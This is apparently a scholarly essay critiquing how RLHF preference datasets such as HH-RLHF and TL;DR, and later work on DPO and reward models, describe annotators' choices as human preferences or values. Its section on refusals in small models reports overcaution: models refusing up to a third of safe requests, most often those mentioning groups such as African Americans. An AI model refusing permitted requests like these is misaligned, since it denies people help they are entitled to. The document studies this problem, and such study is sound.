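The figures reflect what the first model could write more than what annotators thought an assistant should write. Chehbouni and colleagues explain the unhelpful replies by saying that annotators "preferred selecting a failing model response over a toxic one". But the annotators selected the toxic reply, as the task required, and the other reply was labelled "chosen". A nonsense reply got that label because it was no use to someone trying to make the model misbehave, and a harmful reply got it when the alternative was even worse.

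The audit's method has weaknesses. The auditors sorted the replies themselves and read each conversation only once, so they have no measure of how often two readers would agree. They also defined an acceptable reply on the assumption that the user had asked for something harmful, but some annotators asked harmless questions, such as what the model would write if it were eating alphabet soup, or whether time flows only forward. A plain answer to such a question would be harmless but doesn't clearly fit any of the three categories. Some of these prompts may have followed the researchers' suggestion to test the model with nonsense. Other readers might get different percentages, but they would have to disagree with the auditors about a very large number of replies to find that most were acceptable.

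The alphabet soup question also shows how broad the category "harmless" is in this dataset. The auditors grouped the red-teaming prompts into ten topics, including racist language, theft, pranks, sexual content, privacy, violence and drugs, with one group for irrelevant prompts. The dataset has no label for severity, so training gives a comparison about soup the same weight as one about a violent crime.

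### What reward models learn from both tasks

A reward model for a helpful and harmless chatbot has to learn two conflicting tasks at once. Bai and colleagues found that reward models trained only on helpfulness comparisons did much worse than chance on harmlessness comparisons, and vice versa. The helpfulness models therefore usually gave the higher score to the reply that annotators had marked as more harmful, presumably because that reply often does what the user asked.

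Large reward models trained on both kinds of data did well on both. Bai and colleagues suggest that these models may in effect be classifying the conversation and then scoring the reply by the standard for that type of conversation. If so, the reward model has learned two standards and some way of selecting between them, rather than a single ranking of good behaviour.

Many real requests fall between the two, such as a question about medication from someone who sounds upset. The annotators' choices provide little evidence about how to trade helpfulness against caution in such cases, because each task asked about only one of them. The researchers settled much of the trade-off themselves when they used a larger share of helpfulness prompts in reinforcement learning to make their chatbots less evasive. They report that adjusting this balance could produce chatbots that almost always avoided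 sensitive topics or almost always engaged with them. How cautious a chatbot should be is a question about values, and here the answer depended heavily on a training setting.

Bai and colleagues also tested their reward models on comparisons that Anthropic's researchers had written earlier to test helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness, rather than on their annotators' choices. The best reward model picked the intended reply 86% of the time. People who took the same test for another research team averaged 75%, so Bai and colleagues describe their model as well above human accuracy. Some of the roughly 25% of human choices that differed from Anthropic's must have been mistakes, but a person who disagrees with a company about which reply is more helpful is not necessarily wrong.

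The reward model scored the worse reply much higher in three of these comparisons, all of them about honesty. In the worst case, a question about US presidential elections, it scored a fluent explanation with the wrong number of electors far above a reply in which the assistant admitted to not knowing the answer. Annotators rarely checked facts, so their choices could hardly have trained the model to score such replies correctly.

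*Bot Adversarial Dialogues*, a dataset from outside Anthropic, offers more independent evidence. It contains a few thousand conversations in which people tried to provoke a chatbot, with each of the chatbot's replies labelled as harmful or not. Anthropic's reward models gave significantly lower scores to the replies labelled harmful. Despite the problems with the harmlessness data, the scores track something that other people also recognise as harm.

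### Refusals in small models

In their audit, Chehbouni and colleagues tested what HH-RLHF teaches language models directly. They used DPO to train three small models (GPT-2 large, Pythia 2.8B and OPT 2.7B) on three versions of the dataset: the helpfulness data alone, the full dataset, and the full dataset without comparisons whose prompts contained any of 50 identity terms, such as "Muslim" or "young". They then gave the models prompts from XSTest, which contains both unsafe requests and safe ones that look unsafe, and collected 25 replies to each prompt.

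| Model | Training data | Refused safe prompts | Refused unsafe prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 large | Helpfulness only | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| GPT-2 large | Full dataset | 33.7% | 61.2% |
| GPT-2 large | Without identity terms | 23.2% | 49.2% |
| Pythia 2.8B | Helpfulness only | 0.1% | 1.4% |
| Pythia 2.8B | Full dataset | 16.0% | 44.2% |
| Pythia 2.8B | Without identity terms | 17.2% | 39.3% |
| OPT 2.7B | Helpfulness only | 0.1% | 1.0% |
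| OPT 2.7B | Full dataset | 26.0% | 62.5% |
| OPT 2.7B | Without identity terms | 21.4% | 59.3% |

Adding the harmlessness data taught all three models to refuse many unsafe requests they would otherwise have answered, but it also taught them to refuse between a sixth and a third of the safe requests.

The refusals fell unevenly on different groups. Chehbouni and colleagues took 50 XSTest prompts about discrimination and made versions of each with 50 different identity terms. The GPT-2 model trained on the full dataset refused 92% of safe prompts that mentioned African Americans and 88% of those that mentioned Hispanic people, but only 30% of those with "young" and 20% of those with "older". In HH-RLHF, words such as "Muslim" and "Jewish" are more common in harmlessness prompts, while "old" and "young" are more common in helpfulness prompts. A model could easily learn from this to associate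 certain groups with harmful prompts. No annotator expressed the view that a chatbot should refuse innocent questions about African Americans. The pattern probably comes from the words annotators used in their attacks, not from which replies they picked.

Removing the prompts with identity terms reduced refusals of safe questions about nearly every group, which supports this explanation. The evidence is not conclusive, because the filtering also reduced refusals of unsafe requests in all three models, so part of the effect may come from training on fewer harmlessness comparisons. In Pythia, the overall refusal rate for safe XSTest prompts did not fall.

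The refusal rates are rough because the researchers detected refusals by searching for phrases such as "I'm sorry", which could also count apologies for not understanding the question. The word "sorry" appeared in 20% of the outputs from GPT-2 trained on the full dataset, compared with 0.1% after training on the helpfulness data alone. The models may have been imitating the unhelpful "chosen" replies, in which case some of these refusals express confusion rather than caution.

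The auditors used old models so that any safety behaviour would have to come from HH-RLHF rather than earlier training. That makes the cause easier to identify, but the percentages can't be applied to larger models. Bai and colleagues found that small reward models learn much less well than large ones from a mixture of helpfulness and harmlessness data. When they gave errors on harmlessness comparisons ten times as much weight in training, accuracy on helpfulness fell by 7.4% in their smallest model and by 1.5% in their largest.

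### The quarter of labels that a reward model gets wrong

In *SEAL*, Revel, Cargnelutti and colleagues (2025) tested how well a reward model matches HH-RLHF after training on it. They studied two small reward models from OpenAssistant, an open-source chatbot project. One was trained on other datasets, and the other on those datasets plus HH-RLHF. The model trained on HH-RLHF still scored the "rejected" reply higher in 26% of comparisons, a mismatch the researchers call "alignment resistance".

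The 26% is a share of all 160,800 comparisons in the dataset they used, helpfulness and harmlessness together, or about 42,000 comparisons. (The abstract could give the impression that it applies only to cases where another language model disagreed with the annotators.) The model without HH-RLHF training had matched 57% of the labels, and training raised this to 74%:

| Before training on HH-RLHF | After training | Share of all comparisons |
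|---|---|---|
| Matched the label | Matched the label | 48% |
| Did not match | Matched the label | 26% |
| Did not match | Did not match | 18% |
| Matched the label | Did not match | 8% |

A 74% match is ordinary for this dataset, although the term "alignment resistance" suggests a model that resists human values. Anthropic's much larger reward model, trained on all its data, matched 74% of labels on new comparisons between the first model's replies, and 67% on comparisons between replies from its RLHF models. OpenAssistant's model had an easier test because it had already been trained on the comparisons used to test it. Researchers and annotators agreed only 63% of the time on a sample, so a reward model that matched every label would have to reproduce a lot of individual quirks and mistakes.

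Revel and colleagues looked for the source of the mismatch by having GPT-4 Turbo judge whether each reply was helpful and whether it was harmless. They report that its judgments favored neither reply in 73% of comparisons. When they read some pairs themselves, they often couldn't tell the two replies apart either. Where GPT-4 Turbo's judgments did favor one reply, they matched the label in 86% of the cases that the reward model got right both before and after training, but in only 34% of the cases that the reward model got wrong both times.

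When the reward model persistently disagreed with a label, GPT-4 Turbo usually disagreed with it too. This may be because many of these labels are mistakes, or because the two language models share a bias that the annotators did not have. Revel and colleagues also caution that different language models sometimes judge the same reply differently. The mismatches cannot all count as failures to learn human values, since it is unclear whether the label or the model is closer to those values.

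The same study found signs that training on HH-RLHF teaches a reward model to favor harmless replies. Before training, the model scored replies that GPT-4 Turbo classified as harmless 0.85 points *lower* than others, with other features held constant. After training, it scored them 2.09 points higher. Tone also affected the reward model's preferences. When a language model rewrote a random 1% of the comparisons in a different style while keeping the meaning, the reward model's agreement with the labels fell from 74% to 71%. It was more likely to switch to preferring the "rejected" reply when the rewriting made the "chosen" reply sound less positive.

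### "Alignment with human values"

Bai and colleagues' introduction includes a heading about the benefits of "Alignment with Human Values", and in it they also write that their goal is "not to define or prescribe" what helpful and harmless mean. In their discussion, they say they let annotators' common sense define the terms and "avoided addressing the underlying question" of how deployed models should behave. They add that researchers alone should not answer that question, and suggest that an independent organisation with ethical, legal and cultural expertise could build a better dataset and give more of society a say in its contents.

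Bai and colleagues' defence is that they were testing techniques. Researchers can test whether RLHF moves a chatbot towards a target without damaging its other abilities, even if the target isn't the right one. Annotators' common sense was good enough for that purpose, and the experiment worked. Annotators clearly preferred the trained chatbots to the model those chatbots were trained from. They also preferred the final chatbot's replies to those of professional writers about 57% of the time, though Bai and colleagues warn against reading much into that comparison.

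This is a good defence of the experiment, but it undermines the heading. If the target's content doesn't matter to the test, the test can't show that the content was human values. The same method would presumably have worked with annotators who held different views. Bai and colleagues make a similar point when they warn that anyone who can train a model to be harmless can "flip the sign" and train a harmful one. They also worry that their techniques might align models only "on the surface".

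Elsewhere, Bai and colleagues write that their data "has taught preference models the desired lessons". This is closer to the evidence because it leaves open who desired them. For helpfulness, the lessons came from a small group of American annotators, with considerable guidance from Anthropic. For harmlessness, the annotators were trying to get the worst reply they could, and they chose whichever of two replies they thought was worse, so even a claim about what they preferred needs care.

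## How do later papers describe the data they reuse?

Most researchers who train models on the TL;DR dataset or HH-RLHF did not help collect the data. By the time Chehbouni and colleagues audited HH-RLHF, other papers had cited it more than 1,000 times and developers had trained over 200 models on it. The original papers explain who made the choices and what instructions they received. Later papers often have room for only a sentence about the data, and that sentence can easily omit the annotators and their instructions.

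### What papers on value alignment mean by values

The 94 papers that Smart and colleagues read should have had something to say about values. The researchers began with four papers that each had more than 1,000 citations, one of them the HH-RLHF paper, and collected 576 papers from 2016 to 2024 that cite them. They then dropped papers that used the term "value alignment" without treating values as a central concern. Two co-authors read each paper they kept and answered 13 questions about it. Some of the results are more reliable than others:

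| Finding | Share of papers | How often two readers agreed | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does not define or describe values | 79% | 75% | 0.22 |
| Treats preferences as a stand-in for values | 82% | 86% | 0.47 |
| Names no specific group whose values are meant | 91% | 80% | 0.30 |
| Describes values only in a "thin" way, without social context | 66% | 53% | 0.24 |
| Treats values as unchanging | 53% | 51% | 0.13 |

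Kappa again measures agreement beyond chance. The 75% agreement on whether a paper defines values is only about 8 percentage points above chance, because two readers who each answered "no" for a random 79% of papers would agree 67% of the time (0.79² + 0.21²).

The main finding holds despite the disagreement between readers. If readers found no definition in 79% of all readings, and the two readers disagreed on 25% of papers, then both found no definition in about two thirds of the papers (79% minus half of 25%) and both found one in fewer than a tenth. The results in the last two rows of the table are much less reliable, because the readers disagreed on nearly half the papers. Smart and colleagues report overall agreement of around 85%, but the 15 agreement rates they list average about 70%.

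The choice of starting papers also affects the results. All four are about learning from people's preferences, so the papers that cite them are likely to use preferences too. A sample that started from moral philosophy would probably have produced a figure well below 82%. The choice of starting papers explains the missing definitions less well, because the researchers had already removed papers that mentioned value alignment only in passing.

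A paper can leave values undefined without overclaiming. Smart and colleagues quote a 2018 paper by Leike and colleagues that describes its approach as "agnostic to the ethical paradigm". Leike and colleagues were proposing a way to train a system towards whatever target someone supplies, so they did not need to specify the target. Researchers overclaim when they leave values undefined and then report that a model is aligned with them. The 13 questions don't distinguish papers that mention values as an aim from papers that mention them as a result, so the counts measure how vague the field is about values, not how often it overclaims.

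Two of the survey's figures contradict each other. Smart and colleagues write that 29 of the 94 papers gave the number of annotators, and that 77% of the papers that used human annotators did not. If 29 papers made up the remaining 23%, 126 papers used annotators, more than the researchers read. The two readers also agreed on this question little more often than they would by chance (kappa 0.06), so neither figure is safe to use.

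### When "values" entered the vocabulary

*The Past, Present and Better Future of Feedback Learning* (Kirk, Bean and colleagues, 2023), an earlier survey, gives a firmer count of how many papers document their annotators well. It reviewed 95 papers that had appeared by February 2023. Of the 50 that trained large language models on human feedback, only nine gave solid details about the people who provided it, such as a breakdown by age or education. The papers behind the TL;DR dataset and HH-RLHF are among the nine. Critics can say a lot about who labelled these two datasets because the researchers who built them published more about their annotators than most others did.

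The survey also shows how the language changed. Kirk and colleagues found 22 papers from 2014 to 2019 that used human feedback to train older kinds of language model, and none set out to align a model with human values. The papers discussed preferences, and aimed for translations that kept a writer's personality or chatbots that gave better shopping advice. Few asked people directly what they preferred, and most relied on substitutes, such as the sentiment or length of a user's reply.

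Papers on large language models used more direct feedback, so their evidence about what people prefer was generally better. Their aims were also broader: some researchers wanted text that was more "pro-social" or less "immoral", while others wanted higher-quality output. Kirk and colleagues found it hard to draw a boundary between the two groups. Across the papers, "preferences" could mean usefulness, a taste in style or principles of behaviour, and "values" could mean acceptable social behaviour or simply decisions unlikely to cause harm. Readers can therefore easily mistake different claims in these papers for the same one.

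Papers that criticize these datasets also leave out details. Kirk and colleagues write of HH-RLHF that "just 20 humans contributed 80% of the feedback data". Bai and colleagues reported that figure for a point partway through the project, not for the finished data, but it still shows how few people can shape a dataset.

### How one dataset's limitation became a general trade-off

As part of their audit, Chehbouni and colleagues surveyed the 100 most relevant papers citing Bai and colleagues, as ranked by Google Scholar. They recorded each paper's field, its reason for citing the work, and whether it mentioned a trade-off between helpfulness and harmlessness.

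Fewer than half of the 100 papers were about safety. Most used HH-RLHF to test methods of optimising for human preferences, or cited it as background on learning from human feedback. Researchers comparing two training methods can treat the dataset as a list of pairs with a right answer for each. Their comparison can be sound even if they never learn that annotators in the harmlessness task were picking the worse reply. But they have little reason to find out, and they may describe the labels as what people prefer.

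Bai and colleagues attributed the tension between helpfulness and harmlessness partly to limitations of their data. They thought they had made the tension worse by having annotators pick the more harmful reply. About half of the 100 surveyed papers mention such a trade-off or an "alignment tax", and they present it as a consequence of making models safer. The auditors argue that at least some of it comes from low-quality data and oversimplified objectives.

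Helpfulness and harmlessness sometimes conflict whatever the data. If a user asks how to kill someone, a chatbot cannot both follow the request and avoid the harm. But a chatbot that refuses an innocent question because it contains the word "Muslim" becomes less helpful without becoming any safer. Papers that cite the trade-off to explain such refusals present a fault in one dataset as a general property of safety training.

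The auditors' "half" is a rough figure. They searched for words such as "balance" and "tax", but researchers often use "alignment tax" to mean a loss of general ability, not unnecessary refusals. Google Scholar also ranks frequently cited papers higher, so the survey may describe influential papers better than typical ones.

### What the DPO experiments tested

The paper that introduced DPO used both the TL;DR dataset and HH-RLHF, and later authors often repeat its account of what training on them achieves. Rafailov and colleagues wanted to know whether DPO could match PPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm for RLHF. They tested it on models of up to 6 billion parameters:

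| Task | Who or what made the training choices | Who or what judged the results |
|---|---|---|
| Continuing film reviews in a positive tone | A sentiment classifier | A sentiment classifier |
| Summarising Reddit posts | OpenAI's annotators (TL;DR) | GPT-4, checked against 25 volunteers |
| Summarising news articles | OpenAI's annotators (TL;DR), with no further training | GPT-4 |
| Replying to a single message | Anthropic's annotators (HH-RLHF) | GPT-4 |

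In the film-review task, a program that rates how positive a text is determined which continuation in each pair counted as preferred, so the "preference pairs" contain no human preferences. The task is still a good test of an algorithm, because the researchers had a known target and could measure exactly how well each method reached it. DPO did better than PPO.

On Reddit posts, GPT-4 preferred the DPO model's summaries to the users' own about 61% of the time, compared with 57% for PPO. On news articles, DPO won 36% of comparisons with the reference summaries and PPO won 26%. In dialogue, DPO was the only method whose replies beat the "chosen" replies in HH-RLHF without a great deal of extra computation.

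In the dialogue comparison, both the DPO model's reply and the "chosen" reply from HH-RLHF could be wrong. One message in the test set asks what 7 plus 2 is, and the "chosen" reply is "11". The DPO model answered nine, but then rambled about an invented "arithmetic-prefix method". GPT-4 rated the "11" reply as better and called it accurate. Rafailov and colleagues included this example in their paper and noted GPT-4's mistake. They did not check GPT-4's judgments on dialogue against human judges, so it is unclear how common such mistakes were.

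The DPO researchers compared human and GPT-4 judgements of the summaries. The 25 human volunteers were Stanford students, recent graduates or visitors, mostly from computer science. In 272 judgements of DPO summaries against PPO summaries, they chose DPO's 58% of the time. When asked only which summary better covered the important points, GPT-4 chose DPO's 47% of the time, which would have made PPO the winner. When also asked which summary was more concise, it chose DPO's 54% of the time.

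Rafailov and colleagues used the second question for their main results because GPT-4 otherwise favoured longer and more repetitive summaries than people did. On the DPO–PPO pairs, GPT-4 then agreed with a volunteer 67% of the time, while volunteers agreed with each other 65% of the time. The researchers acknowledge that the wording of the prompt affects the results. Adjusting an automatic judge to match human judges is sensible, but the human judges here were a small group from one university.

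Together, the experiments are good evidence that DPO uses a set of comparisons at least as well as PPO does, but they provide little information about whose preferences the comparisons record.

### From "with human preferences" to "human preference alignment"

Two abstracts of the DPO paper differ by a few words. In a workshop version, Rafailov and colleagues report that DPO can fine-tune language models "with human preferences" as well as existing algorithms or better. In the full paper, they write that DPO can fine-tune them "to align with human preferences", which describes the result of training rather than the data used in it.

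Later summaries go a little further. *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) explains the method's mathematics and what minimising its loss achieves. So does the textbook *Foundations of Large Language Models* (2025), which presents DPO as an alternative to training a reward model. Here is the chain from the original summaries to the textbook, with the four levels of claim introduced at the start:

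| Where | Wording | Aim or result? | Level of claim, as worded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stiennon and colleagues, on their reward model | "as judged by our labelers" | Result | 2: these annotators |
| Rafailov and colleagues, workshop abstract | fine-tune models "with human preferences" | Result | 2, if the phrase means the training data |
| Rafailov and colleagues, full abstract | fine-tune models "to align with human preferences" | Result | 3: people in general |
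| *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* | "directly train the policy to satisfy human preferences" | An aim that reads like a result | 3 |
| *Foundations of Large Language Models* | "we can achieve human preference alignment" | Result | 3 |

Apart from the one with 25 volunteers, this chain includes no new experiment on a wider group of people. The claim rose from the second level to the third only because its wording changed, which is slippage.

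The full abstract's claim that DPO aligns models with human preferences "as well as or better than existing methods" is partly defensible because it compares methods. If existing methods fit the choices of a few dozen annotators, then DPO fits them too, and the comparison is true however one reads "human preferences". The survey and the textbook drop the comparison and state only that the training satisfies human preferences or achieves alignment with them. Whether that is true depends on which humans are meant.

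The survey's phrase "train the policy to satisfy human preferences" could describe either the outcome of the training or its purpose, which the training may not achieve. Many readers will take it as the outcome, because the phrase follows a derivation and explains what happens when the loss gets smaller. The mathematics shows only that a smaller loss means a better fit to the recorded choices.

The textbook also attributes the preferences to users, describing DPO as optimising a model "based on user preferences". OpenAI's annotators were not users of a summarising tool in any ordinary sense. They judged summaries of strangers' posts, using criteria OpenAI had taught them. The description fits the helpfulness half of Anthropic's project better, since annotators there wrote their own requests and judged the replies. It doesn't fit the harmlessness half, where they were trying to make the chatbot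 misbehave.

Rafailov and colleagues also describe the data in broader terms than it supports. In their introduction, they write that preference datasets in general represent what "humans find safe and helpful", and they later describe the labels in HH-RLHF as marking the "human-preferred response". But in the harmlessness comparisons, the response labelled as preferred is the one the annotator passed over, and the audit found that most such responses were harmful or useless. Elsewhere in the paper they are more exact, writing for instance that DPO finds the model that best satisfies "the preferences", meaning those in the dataset.

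### "Carriers of genuine human values"

Unlike the DPO chain, which stops at preferences, a chain that begins with HH-RLHF reaches the fourth level, human values. In the introduction to *Elephant in the Room*, a study of the quality of the reward models used in alignment research, Liu, Yi and colleagues (2024) write that existing methods align language models with "genuine human values implicitly expressed in human preference datasets", and they cite the HH-RLHF paper as an example of such a dataset. A page later they write, "we find that preference data serves as the carriers of genuine human values".

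Both statements are presented as results, the first as a description of what existing methods do and the second as a finding. But none of the experiments tests whether the annotators' choices express values. The researchers base their claim on reflection about how alignment training works. The data does stand in for people in that training, but it doesn't follow that the data contains their values.

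The paper's next step makes the claim stranger. Having found many apparent errors in HH-RLHF, the researchers asked GPT-4 to pick the better reply in each pair, four times over, without regard to the original label. For a training set of about 76,000 comparisons, the results were:

| GPT-4's verdict | Comparisons | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Same choice as the original label | 51,714 | 68% |
| Opposite choice | 20,938 | 27% |
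| Removed as vague, toxic, repetitive or empty | 3,604 | 5% |

The "cleaned" dataset consists of the first two groups. The paper defines "Opposite" in the same words as "Same", evidently by mistake, but the intended meaning is clear. If the original choices reflected human values, GPT-4's choices contradicted those values in more than a quarter of cases, and the researchers treated GPT-4's choices as the reliable ones.

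Some labels surely were mistakes, and the researchers could argue that correcting them brings out the values underneath. But GPT-4 was also answering a different question from Anthropic's annotators. The researchers told it to give helpfulness and harmlessness equal weight, whereas the annotators had judged helpfulness in one task and harmfulness in the other. An annotator who picked the more useful of two replies and a model that preferred the more cautious one could both have followed their instructions correctly.

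The harmlessness comparisons had the most problems. In one harmlessness test set of about 2,300 pairs, GPT-4 chose the reply labeled as better in only 35%, and the researchers removed 39% as toxic because even the "chosen" reply was harmful. Chehbouni and colleagues found a similar share of harmful "chosen" replies by reading them.

For the evaluation, the researchers hired three postgraduates, whom they describe as "well-educated", to compare replies from chatbots trained with different reward models against the dataset's "chosen" replies. The researchers paid them five cents per judgement and expected each judgement to take about 20 seconds. The chatbot trained with the best of the four reward models won 80% of its comparisons and lost 2%, while the one trained with the worst won 51% and lost 25%.

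These results support the main argument of Liu, Yi and colleagues that researchers should test a reward model before relying on it. Some models they tested did worse than random guessing on parts of the cleaned data. The argument would be just as strong if the introduction had called HH-RLHF a record of annotators' choices.

### When no annotator made the choice

In that project, GPT-4 replaced annotators who had already done the work. Other developers never hire annotators for most of their comparisons. They use AI feedback instead, meaning a language model produces the preference labels. Smart and colleagues found so many such papers that they added to their list a question about whether the researchers had consulted any humans. One example they cite is UltraFeedback, a dataset Cui and colleagues introduced in 2023.

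A comparison labelled by a model looks the same in a data file as one labelled by a person, so it is easy to call both "preferences". *Skywork-Reward-V2* (Liu, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) lists UltraFeedback among datasets that researchers have built "to model human preferences", and in the next sentence lists it among those that used automatic methods instead of human annotators.

It is reasonable to use a language model's choices in place of people's, since they might be a good guide to what people would choose, but they need to be checked against real people's choices. Rafailov and colleagues found that GPT-4 preferred longer and more repetitive summaries than their volunteers did. A reward model trained on GPT-4's choices would have learned GPT-4's preferences, even if the data were labelled as human preferences.

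Skywork AI used both kinds of label to develop Skywork-Reward-V2, a family of eight reward models. Its developers gathered 40 million comparisons from more than 40 public sources and kept 26 million for training. The work had two stages.

The smaller stage produced about 1 million comparisons. Human annotators checked some of the labels, and language models produced others, using the human-checked pairs as examples. The annotators could consult search engines and other language models but were not allowed to leave the decision entirely to a model. They followed guidelines that a language model had drafted for each comparison. The developers "still consider this process 'human annotation'".

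In the larger stage, people did no labelling. The developers kept the existing labels that agreed with a reward model from the first stage, and used language models to judge the rest. They had also trained a separate reward model only on human-checked pairs, and used it as a filter "to approximate the 'true' human preference distribution". Their figures imply that about 25 million of the 26 million training comparisons came from this stage.

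The finished reward models nevertheless predict people's choices well. Liu, Zeng and colleagues tested theirs on seven benchmarks, one of which contains 16,000 votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors compare two chatbots' replies. Their main 8-billion-parameter model matched 77% of the votes, compared with 68% for GPT-4o and 64% for the best earlier open reward model they tested. This is evidence for a third-level claim about people who vote on Chatbot Arena, and few of the papers discussed so far have anything comparable. The 77% was also the model's lowest score of the seven. That may be because voters disagree with one another, which limits how well any reward model can score, while several of the other benchmarks have answers that can be checked.

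An experiment on the human annotators shows what kind of judgement the benchmarks reward. The developers started from a reward model with an average score of 71.0 and added comparisons that people had checked under three sets of conditions:

| What annotators had | Average score | Gain |
|---|---|---|
| The conversation and the two replies | 71.4 | 0.4 |
| Also a description of the task and guidelines for judging it | 72.1 | 1.1 |
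| Also the full protocol, with search engines and language models | 74.2 | 3.2 |

Of the three methods, having annotators read two replies and pick one comes closest to recording a preference, and it improved the model least. The gains came mostly from guidance and fact-checking. This is a strong reason for a developer who wants accurate chatbots to use the full protocol. But the more an annotator's choice depends on a guideline and a search result, the less it reveals about what the annotator would have liked. Liu, Zeng and colleagues recognise this in their limitations section, where they contrast their protocol with projects in which annotators "provide their own preferences" and warn that their protocol may miss the preferences of minorities.

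Their main text uses the word more loosely, describing the process as finding "incorrect" preferences, which the developers corrected by swapping the chosen and rejected replies. A model trained with these swapped pairs scored higher on all seven benchmarks. A label can be incorrect if it marks a false answer as better or if the annotator clicked on the wrong reply, but it is much less clear how a person's preference could be incorrect because it doesn't match language models' judgments. In such sentences, "preference" means any label that marks one text as better than another, whether a person or a model produced it.

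Mixing so many sources also removes the information that a second-level claim needs. For the TL;DR dataset, we can name the annotators' employer and summarise their instructions. But a reward model trained on more than 40 sources has learned from people and language models that followed different instructions, so its scores do not reflect any single group or standard.

### Human preference data open to inspection in 2026

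People labelled a small share of the public comparisons. Liu, Zeng and colleagues assigned all the comparisons that people had originally labelled to the smaller stage of their project. If that stage held about 1 million comparisons, people had labelled at most about one in 40 of the public comparisons the team gathered.

A few open datasets of human choices include some information about the people who made the choices. The TL;DR dataset and HH-RLHF do, although their surveys of annotators were partial and anonymous. OpenAssistant's conversations come from about 13,000 people. Smart and colleagues single it out as the exception, since the annotator pools reported in the literature usually have fewer than 100 people. The HelpSteer datasets also use human annotators, and the Chatbot Arena votes come from visitors who chose to take part.

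Much of the newer work draws on the same material. Liu, Zeng and colleagues found that 16 of the 20 highest-ranked models on RewardBench, the first benchmark for reward models, used the same base model or very similar training data. They concluded that open preference datasets had improved little since September 2024. Other developers keep their comparisons private, so outsiders cannot check descriptions of them against the data. The InternLM2 reward models, for example, were trained on 2.4 million private comparisons.

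## Does an annotator's choice reveal a preference, and does a preference reveal a value?

The claim that a preference dataset contains human values rests on two inferences, that annotators preferred what they chose and that they value what they preferred. Either can fail while the other holds. An annotator who clicks on the wrong reply has chosen something they didn't prefer. Someone may prefer reading celebrity gossip to reading the news without thinking that gossip matters more.

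### What a choice has to measure

A measurement can be consistent and still lack construct validity if it doesn't measure the intended concept. Counting the books in someone's house gives the same answer every time but is a poor measure of how much they have read. In RLHF, the measurement is a click or a rating, and the concept is usually "preference", "helpfulness" or "harmlessness".

Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, find three assumptions in the way researchers use this data:

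1. Each annotator has a preference about the output.
2. The task captures that preference.
3. When annotators disagree, combining their answers recovers the true signal.

Other researchers had already challenged the third assumption by pointing out that people may disagree because they value different things. Ghafouri and colleagues focus on the first two. They argue that there is little point in debating how to combine preferences before checking that the answers are preferences. They consider the assumptions reasonable when annotators agree on what they are judging, already have stable views about it, and use an interface that doesn't distort those views.

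### Answers without a preference behind them

Survey researchers and psychologists have long known that people answer questions on which they have no opinion. The political scientist Philip Converse called such answers non-attitudes in 1964, after finding that many people gave almost random answers when asked the same political question months apart. Ghafouri and colleagues found possible cases in PRISM, a dataset in which people from many countries scored chatbot replies. One annotator saw the same exchange three times, in which the user says "Hello" and the chatbot offers to help, and scored it 10, 50 and 100. Those scores are hard to explain by a stable preference.

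A constructed preference is one that a person forms on the spot from whatever considerations come to mind. When a chatbot gave a neutral answer to a question about whether Kanye West is a good role model, a PRISM annotator scored the answer 87 on one occasion and 54 on another. Perhaps it seemed balanced the first time and evasive the second. Such a judgement still carries some information. Ghafouri and colleagues accept that someone who would choose reply A in 75% of contexts has a weak preference for it, and that training on this preference can be defensible.

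The third kind of failure is a measurement artefact, an answer caused by the measurement itself, for example by a misread question or a confusing scale. In one PRISM exchange, the chatbot only repeated the user's message. An annotator scored this reply 1 the first time and 47 the second, when they probably didn't read it properly.

The researchers classified 44 cases in which a PRISM annotator had given the same reply scores at least 15 points apart. They attributed 25 to non-attitudes, 14 to constructed preferences, 4 to artefacts and 1 to a real but unsettled view. These labels are the researchers' interpretations, since they could not ask the annotators what they were thinking. They also used the content of each exchange to choose its label, so their finding that greetings produce non-attitudes is partly a result of how they assigned the labels.

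Annotators can also understand the question differently. One might take "helpful" to mean informative, and another might take it to mean emotionally supportive. Each could answer consistently, so repeating the questions would not expose the problem. Researchers would have to interview annotators or compare how different groups respond to the same items.

### How often annotators contradict themselves

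Ghafouri and colleagues measured how common inconsistency is by counting pairs of very similar prompts, or replies to them, that the same annotator had scored at least 15 points apart. They used PRISM and *PluriHarms* (Li, Mire and colleagues, 2026), a dataset in which 100 people rated how harmful 150 prompts were, from 0 to 100. By this measure, 136 of 683 pairs in PRISM (20%) and 240 of 673 in PluriHarms (36%) were inconsistent.

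Both counts include differences that may have been justified. The PRISM pairs had similar prompts, but their replies could differ. Only 65 of the 136 inconsistent pairs involved identical replies, so in the other 71 the annotator may have liked one reply better. A check in the appendix, using a much larger pool of pairs, gives a rate of 55% for PRISM. Neither figure reliably estimates how often annotators contradicted themselves.

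The PluriHarms count comes from seven pairs of prompts. In four of them, the researchers judged one prompt to be more harmful. In one of these four, the first prompt asks how a school records grades, and the second, more intrusive prompt asks what personal details it keeps about its pupils. An annotator who rated the second prompt much more harmful was doing what the researchers expected. The percentages in their appendix imply that about 106 of the 240 "inconsistent" pairs were of this kind.

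The three pairs that the researchers considered equivalent are a better test:

| What both prompts ask about | Average rating, first wording | Average rating, second wording | Annotators whose ratings differed by more than 30 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| The education of Goldman Sachs executives | 6 | 6 | 5% |
| Finding weaknesses in an app | 48 | 49 | 22% |
| Overriding a nuclear reactor's safety systems | 80 | 65 | 24% |

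One annotator rated the two reactor prompts 100 and 0. Annotators were consistent when a prompt was plainly innocent, but much less so on technical subjects that most of them probably knew little about. However, a single researcher decided which pairs were equivalent, and some of those decisions are debatable. An annotator could reasonably see a difference between the two app prompts, since one asks how a researcher would look for weaknesses "without exploiting them" and the other asks for detailed steps.

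### What happened when the researchers filtered annotators

Ghafouri and colleagues report in their abstract that removing inconsistent annotators flipped the majority's verdict on harm for 18.6% of prompts and moved average ratings by more than 13 points out of 100, but the details in the paper support smaller numbers.

The more consistent half of annotators gave harm ratings that were 13 points higher on average than those of the less consistent half. The overall average lies midway between the two, so removing the less consistent half would raise it by about 6.6 points.

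To reach a verdict on each prompt, the researchers repeatedly drew five annotators and counted the prompt as harmful if most of them rated it above 50. Compared with drawing from all annotators, leaving out the less consistent half flipped the verdict on 17 of the 150 prompts, or about 11%, and leaving out the more consistent half flipped it on 11 prompts. The two counts add up to 28 prompts, or 18.7%, which may be where the headline figure comes from.

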